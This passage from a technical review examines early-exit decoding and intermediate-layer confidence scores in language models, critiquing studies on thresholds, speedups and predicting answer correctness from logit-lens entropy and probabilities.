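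Using several heads creates another problem, because Valade sets each threshold on all tokens, while a later head handles only those that earlier heads passed on. Suppose the second head's threshold accepts 60 of 100 tokens, and its predictions agree with the last layer's on 54 of them, which meets a target of 0.9. If the first head has already taken 30 of those 60, including 29 on which the second head would have agreed, the second head agrees on only 25 of the 30 it handles, or 83%. Setting the second threshold on the tokens that reach the second head would fix this.

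The results for Pythia-2.8B show what different targets cost. PIQA is a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question.

| Target agreement | Speedup | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (full model) | 0% | 0.742 |
| 0.90 | 12.0% | 0.730 |
| 0.80 | 20.2% | 0.707 |
| 0.50 | 58.6% | 0.615 |

Valade calculated these speedups from the average exit layer, which leaves out the computation done by the heads. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers, vectors with 2,560 entries and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one head takes about as much computation as 1.6 layers. A token that passes all four heads without exiting therefore needs extra computation equal to more than six layers, about a fifth of the network. At a target of 0.90, this extra computation could cancel the whole speedup.

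Using the early tokens only as a draft avoids the loss of accuracy. In speculative decoding, the full model checks a batch of draft tokens in one pass and replaces the first one it rejects. With an entropy threshold and a target of 0.9, the full Pythia-2.8B model accepted 88.8% of the draft tokens. This is close to the target, which suggests that the thresholds also worked on text the model was generating.

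### Thresholds with a guarantee

Choosing the loosest threshold that passes on one sample favours thresholds that were lucky. Risk control adds a safety margin. Someone sets a tolerance for the average loss, here the rate of disagreement, and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. For a loss between 0 and 1 measured on $n$ independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple rule for testing one threshold:

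$$\text{observed loss} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \;\le\; \text{tolerance}$$

With 500 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.055, so the observed disagreement rate must be at most 4.5% to meet a tolerance of 10%. With 5,000 examples, the observed rate can be as high as about 8%. Trying many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes, so one can start with the strictest and stop at the first failure. In the table of ten tokens, this procedure would choose 0.4 nats for a target of 0.8, because the next threshold fails.

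CALM gives a guarantee of this type for whole outputs. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the average difference between early-exit and full outputs stays within a tolerance. Schuster and colleagues also offer a version that limits the loss of quality, measured against reference answers.

Wynn and colleagues gave models worked examples, some with false labels, and found that later layers could overturn a correct answer after false examples. They therefore changed the loss to compare the early answer with the model's answer to the same question without any examples, instead of with the last layer's answer. The loss is −1 if the examples turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 1 if they did the opposite. If no layer is confident enough, the system uses the answer without examples.

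The standard bounds can be applied after rescaling the loss from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], which turns a tolerance of 0.05 into 0.525. Earlier methods set negative losses to zero, so they gave no credit for helpful examples. At that tolerance, the rescaled version ran 53% fewer layers on average.

All these guarantees assume that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Kaplan measured how much this matters by fitting thresholds on top-token probability for seven kinds of prompt, reading predictions at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers and requiring 90% of early tokens to be acceptable. Four of the seven appear here, with exit rates for the fitted threshold and for 0.98, the lowest single threshold that was safe for all seven.

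| Prompts | Fitted threshold | Exit rate, fitted | Exit rate at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.30 | 96.4% | 50.4% |
| Extracting facts | 0.62 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 21.8% | 9.1% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The two sets of explanations cover the same topics, so the difference comes from the language, or possibly from the translations, which no native speaker checked. This difference fits Wendler and colleagues' finding that Llama-2's middle layers can give an English word high probability before the Chinese one becomes the top prediction.

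### Confident mistakes in early layers

A strict confidence threshold does not help if an early layer is very confident but wrong. Wynn and colleagues found this often in the first half of four Llama models across eight classification tasks, so no confidence threshold could save computation there without losing accuracy. They therefore allowed exits only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. They chose this cutoff by experiment and expect that other tasks may need a different one.

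*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) reports how often BERT-large, a 24-layer text classifier, is confident in a wrong answer at an early layer. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the first three layers were mostly undecided. At layer 4, the model gave the wrong class a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of examples. With an exit threshold of 0.7, all of these would exit there with the wrong answer. The full model gets about 8% of QNLI examples wrong, so later layers must correct at least a third of these mistakes.

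Bajpai and Hanawal train a small linear layer to estimate how reliable each exit's probabilities are. They multiply the top class probability by this estimate, and the model exits if the product passes a threshold. A top probability of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.6 gives 0.54, which would not pass a threshold of 0.7.

The system also adjusts the threshold during use, without access to the correct answers. It tries ten values between 0.5 and 1 and, more and more often, chooses the one with the best average reward, which is the product minus a small penalty for each layer used. On BERT-large, the method was on average 1.85 times as fast as the full model. Its accuracy on QNLI was 92.4%, compared with 92.0% for the full model.

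The reliability estimate depends only on the class probabilities and the layer, so two questions with the same probabilities at layer 4 get the same estimate. Training can lower the estimates for layer 4 in general, but they can't identify which of that layer's confident answers are wrong. The system also uses these estimates to adjust the threshold, so if new text makes them too high, it will treat bad exits as good ones.

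### Errors that build up during generation

When a model generates a longer text, each token read out early becomes part of the input for the next, so occasional disagreements with the last layer can add up. Kaplan tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B with the readout at layer 12, and used the full model's perplexity on the generated text to detect when the text broke down.

| How tokens exited | Perplexity |
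|---|---|
| Never (full model) | 1.70 |
| When top-token probability passed a threshold | 3.2 |
| On a fixed schedule, at the same cost | 14.4 |
| Always | 178 |

When every token exited early, the text typically broke down after about eight tokens. Kaplan then retrained the readout on this text, using the full model's choices as targets. Perplexity fell from 178 to 16.0, but the text still broke down after about nine tokens.

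The gap between 3.2 and 14.4 is good evidence that the confidence score picks suitable tokens, since the schedule ignores the score. But the two methods may not use quite the same amount of computation. Kaplan puts both at half the full amount, but running 12 of 24 layers for every token already takes that much, so the figure probably counts only full passes. The threshold also requires an extra unembedding for each token that doesn't exit, and on this small model an unembedding takes about as much computation as nine layers. If half of the tokens continue to the end, the threshold needs roughly a sixth more computation than the schedule.

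The test takes a smaller share of the computation in a larger model. On Qwen2.5-7B it takes as much computation as 2.4 of the model's 28 layers, and a threshold of 0.85 gave estimated speedups of 1.13 to 1.38, depending on the prompts. Timings on a laptop, with exit rates set by hand, were within about two percent of the estimates.

Low perplexity did not mean that the answers survived. Kaplan gave three models 60 arithmetic problems each, with the readout at half depth.

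| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

Arithmetic had looked like the safest use of early exit. In Qwen2.5-7B, 87% of the readout's tokens on arithmetic prompts were acceptable, a higher share than on any other kind of prompt. The thresholds fitted to arithmetic were between 0.30 and 0.39, looser than either value in the table.

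Averages over tokens hide the effect on answers because only a few tokens determine the answer. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, five of them critical. If the critical tokens are acceptable 60% of the time and the others 90%, the average is still above 89%, but all five critical tokens are acceptable in only about 8% of solutions (if the errors are independent). Kaplan's measure is also lenient at these positions, because several digits may be plausible just before the model writes one. Anyone using early exit for tasks with checkable answers should therefore choose the threshold by how often the answers are correct as well as by agreement.

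### Less to skip in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, asked how much early exit could save with better information than any confidence score provides. Their test exits at a layer when the cosine similarity between its logits and the final layer's logits passes a threshold. A real system would not yet know the final logits. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the loss of accuracy within 5%. They used 100 prompts from each dataset.

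| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Most of the newer models allowed almost no skipping. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training leaves fewer redundant layers. Across Pythia-12B's released training checkpoints, the middle layers became less similar to the last one. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also approached its final logits at later layers than the base version. Wei and colleagues found more potential for skipping in larger models, and more in dense models than in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. But GPT-OSS-20B, a recent mixture-of-experts model, had the most potential of all, so age and architecture alone don't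 determine how much a model can skip.

The results that Wei and colleagues describe as an upper bound are a bound only for exiting when the logits are similar, which is a much stricter condition than having the same top token. CALM's test with known final tokens stopped as soon as the top token matched, which can skip more layers without changing any tokens. Wei and colleagues also applied the final output layer directly to intermediate vectors, with no trained correction. In Kaplan's tests at half depth, at most 1.4% of tokens were acceptable with this method, compared with 61–78% with a trained readout.

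A trained readout would therefore probably allow more skipping than the table suggests. The gain may be limited, though, because in Kaplan's arithmetic results Llama-3.1-8B lost a third of its correct answers even at the stricter threshold. Neither study combined a trained readout with advance knowledge of the final token on these models. That test would show how much of the loss comes from the confidence score and how much from the layers not having the answer yet.

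## Predicting whether the model's answer is correct

Early exit succeeds when an intermediate prediction matches the model's final output, even if that output is wrong. Someone who wants to catch wrong answers usually lets the model finish, so the final layer's top-token probability and entropy are already available. An intermediate layer's score is worth recording only if it improves on these final-layer scores.

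A score can do this even if it is the weaker predictor on its own. In the invented example below, a final-layer probability and an entropy from layer 20 each divide 200 answers into two groups.

| Final-layer probability | Layer 20 entropy | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | low | 50 | 45 |
| 0.9 | high | 50 | 35 |
| 0.6 | low | 50 | 30 |
| 0.6 | high | 50 | 20 |

The AUROC is 0.66 for the final-layer probability, 0.61 for the layer 20 entropy and 0.72 for the two together. If the layer 20 score had been identical to the final-layer score, its AUROC would have been 0.66, but it would have added nothing. The AUROC of an intermediate score alone therefore doesn't show whether the score is useful.

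Most published studies train a classifier on scores from every layer rather than test one score at one layer. A classifier with hundreds of inputs may beat a single final-layer score for reasons that have little to do with layer depth.

### A classifier trained on every layer

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tested six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA and MMLU. The models wrote their own answers. GPT-4o graded the TriviaQA answers that didn't exactly match a reference, and a text search extracted the chosen letter on MMLU. At each layer, the researchers recorded four kinds of feature from the lens's distribution:

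- its entropy
- the rank of the token that the model went on to output
- whether that token is among the most likely tokens that together hold 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the probability
- the surprise of that token, which the paper calls cross-entropy

This gives seven numbers per layer, or 224 for a model with 32 layers. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicted from these numbers whether the answer was right. The table gives the forest's AUROC. Tuned lenses were available for only three of the models.

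| Model | TriviaQA, logit lens | TriviaQA, tuned lens | MMLU, logit lens | MMLU, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.760 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.747 | – | 0.843 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.812 | – | 0.711 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.826 | – | 0.939 | – |

Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 gave AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.78, and the logit-lens classifier did better in every case.

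The logit lens was also slightly ahead of the tuned lens in all six comparisons. With one or two thousand test questions, an AUROC has a sampling error of about 0.01, so the gaps on TriviaQA could be chance. The larger gaps on MMLU may be real. They would make sense if the tuned lens, by matching the final distribution, also reproduces the final layer's confident mistakes. (As printed, the formulas for both lenses leave out the final normalisation, as Zhou and colleagues' formula does.)

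The 0.939 for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU is surprisingly high, especially since a classifier trained on the same model's hidden states reached only 0.728. Formatting is one possible cause. If some outputs contained no option letter and were counted as wrong, they could be identified from the features of the output token. On TriviaQA, questions that a model did not attempt were counted as wrong, so the classifier's score includes recognising refusals, which can be detected without a confidence score.

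### Depth or the number of features

Liu and colleagues also trained one classifier on the final layer's features alone and another on the features of all the other layers. The classifier without the final layer had the higher AUROC for all six models. But in their ranking of features by importance on TriviaQA, the final layer's entropy and cross-entropy came first for every model, and features from about the last five layers generally mattered more than earlier ones.

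These findings are compatible if the final layer has the best individual features but many weaker ones do better together. However, the comparison is uneven because the final-layer classifier has far fewer useful inputs. If a model always outputs its most likely token, that token has rank 1 at the final layer on every question and belongs to every set of most likely tokens. Only entropy and cross-entropy then vary, and the cross-entropy is $-\ln p_1$, which is top-token probability on another scale. In a 32-layer model, the final-layer classifier therefore has two useful inputs, while the other classifier has 217. Liu and colleagues didn't test classifiers with equal numbers of inputs.

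The random forest may put the final layer at a further disadvantage. Each tree splits the training answers until every group contains only correct or only incorrect ones. With a single input, such a tree gives a new answer the label of the training answer with the closest score, whatever the trend across the others. Averaging many trees smooths this only a little, because each tree's random sample includes that closest answer about 63% of the time. Logistic regression avoids the problem by fitting one smooth curve to all the answers.

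### Tool calls

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) show in *MICE for CATs* how much the choice of classifier can matter. They studied tool calls, in which a model writes a command for another program, such as a request to a weather service. At each layer, they took the logit lens's top token at every position to get a preliminary version of the call. They then measured how similar each version was to the final call using BERTScore, a similarity measure based on a separate language model. They gave a classifier these similarities and the model's own confidence in the call, which was the product of the call's token probabilities, leaving out formatting. The models wrote the calls themselves, and a call counted as right only if it exactly matched the reference.

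The test rewards good decisions. A right call earns 1 point, a wrong call costs $c$ points and making no call earns nothing. If a call has probability $p$ of being right, making it is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong call loses 9 points, the system should act only when it is more than 90% confident. The table gives the average points per call over thresholds from 0 to 1, on 750 test queries.

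| Inputs and method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, unadjusted | 0.001 | −0.127 | −0.458 |
| Confidence, random forest | 0.003 | −0.012 | 0.010 |
| Confidence, logistic regression | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Layers, random forest | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Both, logistic regression | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Both, random forest | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
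| Both, random forest, unfamiliar tools | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

For scale, perfect confidence would earn about 0.42 points with Llama-3-8B, because about 42% of its calls were right.

With confidence as the only input, logistic regression scored 0.120 for Llama-3-8B and the random forest scored 0.003. A study that used only random forests would conclude that the intermediate layers raise the score from 0.003 to 0.144, even though logistic regression achieves most of that rise without them. Liu and colleagues' comparison could have the same problem, although their final-layer classifier had two useful inputs and so may have been less affected.

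Against the better baseline, using the layers still adds 0.024 to 0.040 points. On all three models, the full random forest also beat two other ways of recalibrating the confidence, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. It was not consistently better calibrated than they were, so the gain comes mainly from separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

That gain didn't carry over to unfamiliar tools. Subramani and colleagues trained the classifier 50 times, each time leaving out one of the dataset's 50 tools and testing on it. The classifier's scores fell to about the level of the recalibrated confidence. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier because the recalibration methods were trained on every tool. Still, part of what the classifier learned from the layers must have been specific to particular tools.

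The similarities measure whether earlier layers produce the same call as the final one, not how concentrated each layer's distribution is. Subramani and colleagues first tried comparing the layers' full distributions, but this worked significantly worse than comparing the text.

### Entropy at every layer

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing intermediate entropy by itself. It applies the logit lens at every layer to three vectors: the attention output, the feedforward output and the residual stream after both have been added. It keeps only the entropy of each distribution, which gives 96 numbers for a 32-layer model. Each attention or feedforward output is only one of the additions to the residual stream, so its distribution isn't a prediction of the next token. Low entropy in that distribution means that the output strongly favours a few tokens.

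They tested three models on TriviaQA and three other datasets. HaluEval contains correct and hallucinated answers, SQuAD2.0 has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. The table gives AUROCs. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last layer is 41 in Gemma, 31 in Llama and 27 in Qwen. The "residual" column uses logistic regression on the residual stream's entropy at every layer, and the last two columns use all three entropies.

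| Model and dataset | Best layer | Best layer alone | All layers, residual | All layers, three entropies | Same, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, HaluEval | 1 | 0.699 | 0.797 | 0.896 | 0.928 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SQuAD2.0 | 2 | 0.749 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HotpotQA | 40 | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.943 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 40 | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.886 | 0.911 |
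| Llama-3-8B, HaluEval | 10 | 0.727 | 0.825 | 0.873 | 0.914 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD2.0 | 11 | 0.754 | 0.825 | 0.881 | 0.917 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 31 | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.925 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 31 | 0.834 | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HaluEval | 21 | 0.633 | 0.775 | 0.860 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD2.0 | 4 | 0.733 | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 27 | 0.760 | 0.799 | 0.875 | 0.924 |
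| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 27 | 0.720 | 0.738 | 0.778 | 0.810 |

On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, entropy best predicts correctness at the last layer in Llama and Qwen and at the second-to-last layer in Gemma. On HaluEval and SQuAD2.0, the best layer ranges from 1 to 21, so a layer chosen on one model or dataset may be a poor choice for another.

Combining the residual entropies of all layers also helps more on HaluEval and SQuAD2.0, where it raises the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14, than on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where the gain is at most 0.04. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the combination does slightly worse than the best layer alone.

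Adding the attention and feedforward entropies to the residual entropies improves the prediction. In the neural-network version, the average AUROC over the 12 pairs was 0.868 with the residual entropies alone, 0.897 with attention added, 0.893 with feedforward added and 0.909 with all three. Each addition helped on every pair. The attention entropies helped more for Gemma, while the feedforward entropies helped more for Llama on HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

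Yang and colleagues checked whether the larger number of inputs explains the improvement. In control runs, where scores were somewhat lower throughout, the neural network averaged 0.817 on the residual entropies. Feeding it three copies of the same entropies raised the average to 0.829. The copies contain no new information, so extra inputs alone help a little. The average was 0.853 when the researchers compressed all three entropies to one number per layer, and 0.869 with the full set, so most of the improvement comes from the information in the extra entropies. These controls test only the effect of adding entropies, not the effect of using all layers instead of one.

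One of the study's baselines makes the intermediate layers look more valuable than they are. It averages the final layer's entropy over the answer and has an AUROC of only 0.593 for Llama on TriviaQA, while the table shows 0.834 for the entropy of Llama's last layer on the same data. Both numbers come from the model's output distribution, so they presumably differ because they use different token positions. Any method that uses the better positions would beat this baseline, even without intermediate layers.

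Another alternative to entropy is the distance between each layer's distribution and the final one. Yang and colleagues measured this distance at every layer, apparently in Llama-3-8B, and found that it did worse than their method, though their method uses three numbers per layer and the distance only one. Compared with residual entropy, which also uses one number per layer, the distance did better on TriviaQA (0.868 against 0.854) but worse on the other three datasets, most clearly on HaluEval (0.762 against 0.871).

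### Answers that the model didn't write

Yang and colleagues ran each model over finished texts, with equal numbers of right and wrong examples, instead of letting the models answer freely and grading the results. The labels for HaluEval and SQuAD2.0 come with the benchmarks. The paper describes the HotpotQA and TriviaQA examples only as the product of a fixed preprocessing procedure and doesn't make clear who wrote the answers.

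The meaning of a high AUROC depends on whether the model wrote the wrong answers or the benchmark supplied them. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia. If it writes the answer itself, it will write "Sydney", and a useful detector has to catch that confident mistake. A benchmark might instead supply "Perth", to which the model already assigns a low probability. A detector could catch every supplied error like this and still miss the errors the model makes itself.

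Entropy is also less informative when the dataset supplies the answers, as HaluEval does with one right and one wrong answer to each question. Before the first token of the answer, the model's distribution depends only on the question, so its entropy is the same for both answers. Any difference in entropy must arise after the model has read part of the answer, where it may also reflect the answer's length or wording. A hallucinated answer that another model wrote could easily differ from the reference answer in both length and wording.

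The best layers in Gemma fit this explanation. Readings from layers 1 and 2 may mostly reflect the token just read, so they are unlikely to contain a judgement about whether an answer is true. SQuAD2.0 has a different complication, because its own labels mark whether the passage contains an answer to the question, not whether a particular answer is right.

The large gains from combining residual entropies occur on these two datasets. These gains show that intermediate entropies can help identify text that a benchmark labels as unsupported, but they are weak evidence that the entropies can help detect a model's own mistakes.

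Yang and colleagues also trained their classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. The average AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.907 when they trained and tested it on the same dataset, and no pairing fell below 0.79. This is much better transfer than Subramani and colleagues found for unfamiliar tools, and a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to explain it. A quirk that several datasets share, such as wrong answers being longer, still could. Testing the trained classifier on answers the models wrote themselves would show how much of the performance remains.

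### What the final probability leaves out

In multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters in this format, on five datasets of 10,000 questions each. Their baseline was the final layer's top-token probability, after rescaling the probabilities of options A to D to sum to 1.

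The method follows the running sum of the feedforward networks' updates from layer to layer, without using a lens, and describes its path with 11 measures, two of which are identical. The measures include the size of each update, the angle between successive updates and how closely the sum so far points in its final direction. A form of logistic regression that favours small or zero weights receives each measure twice, once alone and once multiplied by the top-token probability, which makes about 1,600 inputs for an 80-layer model.

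Eusebi and colleagues evaluated the scores by letting the system withhold its least confident answers. They calculated the error rate among the accepted answers for each possible number accepted, then averaged these rates. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower values are better. If four answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.146. The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 100, for six of the 45 combinations. HaluSum is a set of questions about document summaries.

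| Model and dataset | Top-token probability | With path measures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 50.51 | 28.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 26.47 | 22.65 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MMLU | 11.63 | 11.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 7.25 | 5.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluSum | 42.19 | 21.13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HaluSum | 25.56 | 8.82 |

The path measures predicted correctness better than top-token probability in 41 of the 45 combinations, with the largest gains where top-token probability did worst. Even without that probability as an input, they did better in 35 combinations.

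However, the baseline wasn't fitted to the training questions. A model might choose option A too often on one dataset, making its confident A's less reliable than its confident C's. A classifier trained on the final probabilities of all four options could learn this. A classifier trained on the path measures might learn it too, if they indirectly reveal which letter the model chose. Without a trained final-layer baseline, it isn't clear how much of the gain requires the earlier layers.

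Eusebi and colleagues also grouped the answers by top-token probability and found that their classifier could still separate right answers from wrong ones within nearly every group. This is good evidence that top-token probability doesn't capture everything the classifier uses, though the additional information could be in the probabilities of the other three options.

The path measures have no simple relationship to correctness, and an answer that settles early can be wrong. In two MMLU answers from Qwen2.5-14B, both with a probability of about 0.97, the running sum turned towards its final direction early in the network for the wrong answer but not for the right one. But on HaluSum, the classifier for the same model treated alignment around the middle of the network as a sign that the answer was right. The researchers fitted a separate classifier for each model and dataset. When they left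 out one dataset in preliminary tests, the method beat top-token probability in only some combinations.

Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, tested a method that needs no training, so the number of inputs to a classifier can't affect its results. They asked models to rate their own answers from 0 to 9, averaged the logits for the rating over the last several layers, and used the expected rating as the confidence. For Llama-3-8B, the average ECE over three datasets was 0.032, compared with 0.126 for the best of four other methods. The AUROC improved much less, from 0.605 for the strongest alternative to 0.616. On MMLU the ECE was only 0.004, but the AUROC was 0.551, so the confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of averaging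 layers from the effect of using the expected rating.

### A fair comparison of probability and entropy

None of these studies compares top-token probability with entropy at the same intermediate layers. Liu and colleagues recorded entropy and the probability of the model's eventual output, which differs from the top-token probability whenever another token is the most probable at that layer. Yang and colleagues used only entropy, while Subramani and colleagues and Eusebi and colleagues took probabilities only from the final layer. Comparisons at the final layer found small differences between the two scores, so a test at earlier layers needs to hold everything else fixed.

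The model should generate its own answers, and a grader should label each one once, keeping refusals separate, so that every score is tested against the same labels. The researcher should compute top-token probability and entropy from the same distribution, at the same layers and token positions, then repeat the test with a second readout method in case the result depends on the first. The distribution should cover the full vocabulary or at least three options, because with two options the scores rank the answers identically.

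It helps to record the top-token probability as $-\ln p_1$. This keeps the ranking the same but spreads out the probabilities close to 1, which suits logistic regression. It also puts the score in nats, the same unit as entropy.

The simplest test, which needs no classifier, is to compute the AUROC of each score at each layer, choose the best layer for each score on validation questions, and compare the two on new questions. A logistic regression on the final layer's $-\ln p_1$ and entropy provides a baseline for testing whether the intermediate scores add information. Adding the intermediate probability, the intermediate entropy, or both to this baseline shows what each contributes. Repeating these comparisons with scores from all layers shows whether they predict correctness better than scores from a single layer.

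A shuffled control can directly test the effect of giving the classifier extra inputs. The researcher groups questions with nearly the same final-layer scores, then randomly reassigns the intermediate scores among the questions in each group, keeping each question's intermediate scores together as a set. The classifier still has the same number of inputs, and the intermediate scores relate to the final-layer scores in much the same way, but they no longer add information about whether a particular answer is right.

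The last requirement is a task that was not used for training or for choosing the layer. The AUROCs below are invented to show how the results might look.

| Inputs | Familiar tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Final layer and shuffled intermediate scores | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Final layer and intermediate probability | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Final layer and intermediate entropy | 0.80 | 0.77 |
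| Final layer and both | 0.80 | 0.77 |

In this case, the intermediate layers would help predict whether the answer is correct on familiar tasks, and the shuffled scores would show that the improvement isn't due to the number of inputs. Top-token probability from these layers would add nothing once entropy was included, and only the gain from entropy would remain on a new task.

Such a test needs more questions than most of these studies used. With 1,500 test questions and an AUROC near 0.8, the standard error is about 0.012. Both scores are computed on the same questions, so their errors partly cancel when the scores are compared. If the errors have a 0.9 correlation, the standard error of the difference is about $0.012 \times \sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.005$, and a true difference of 0.01 would be hard to tell from chance. With 6,000 questions, the standard error would halve, and a difference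 of 0.01 would usually be detectable.
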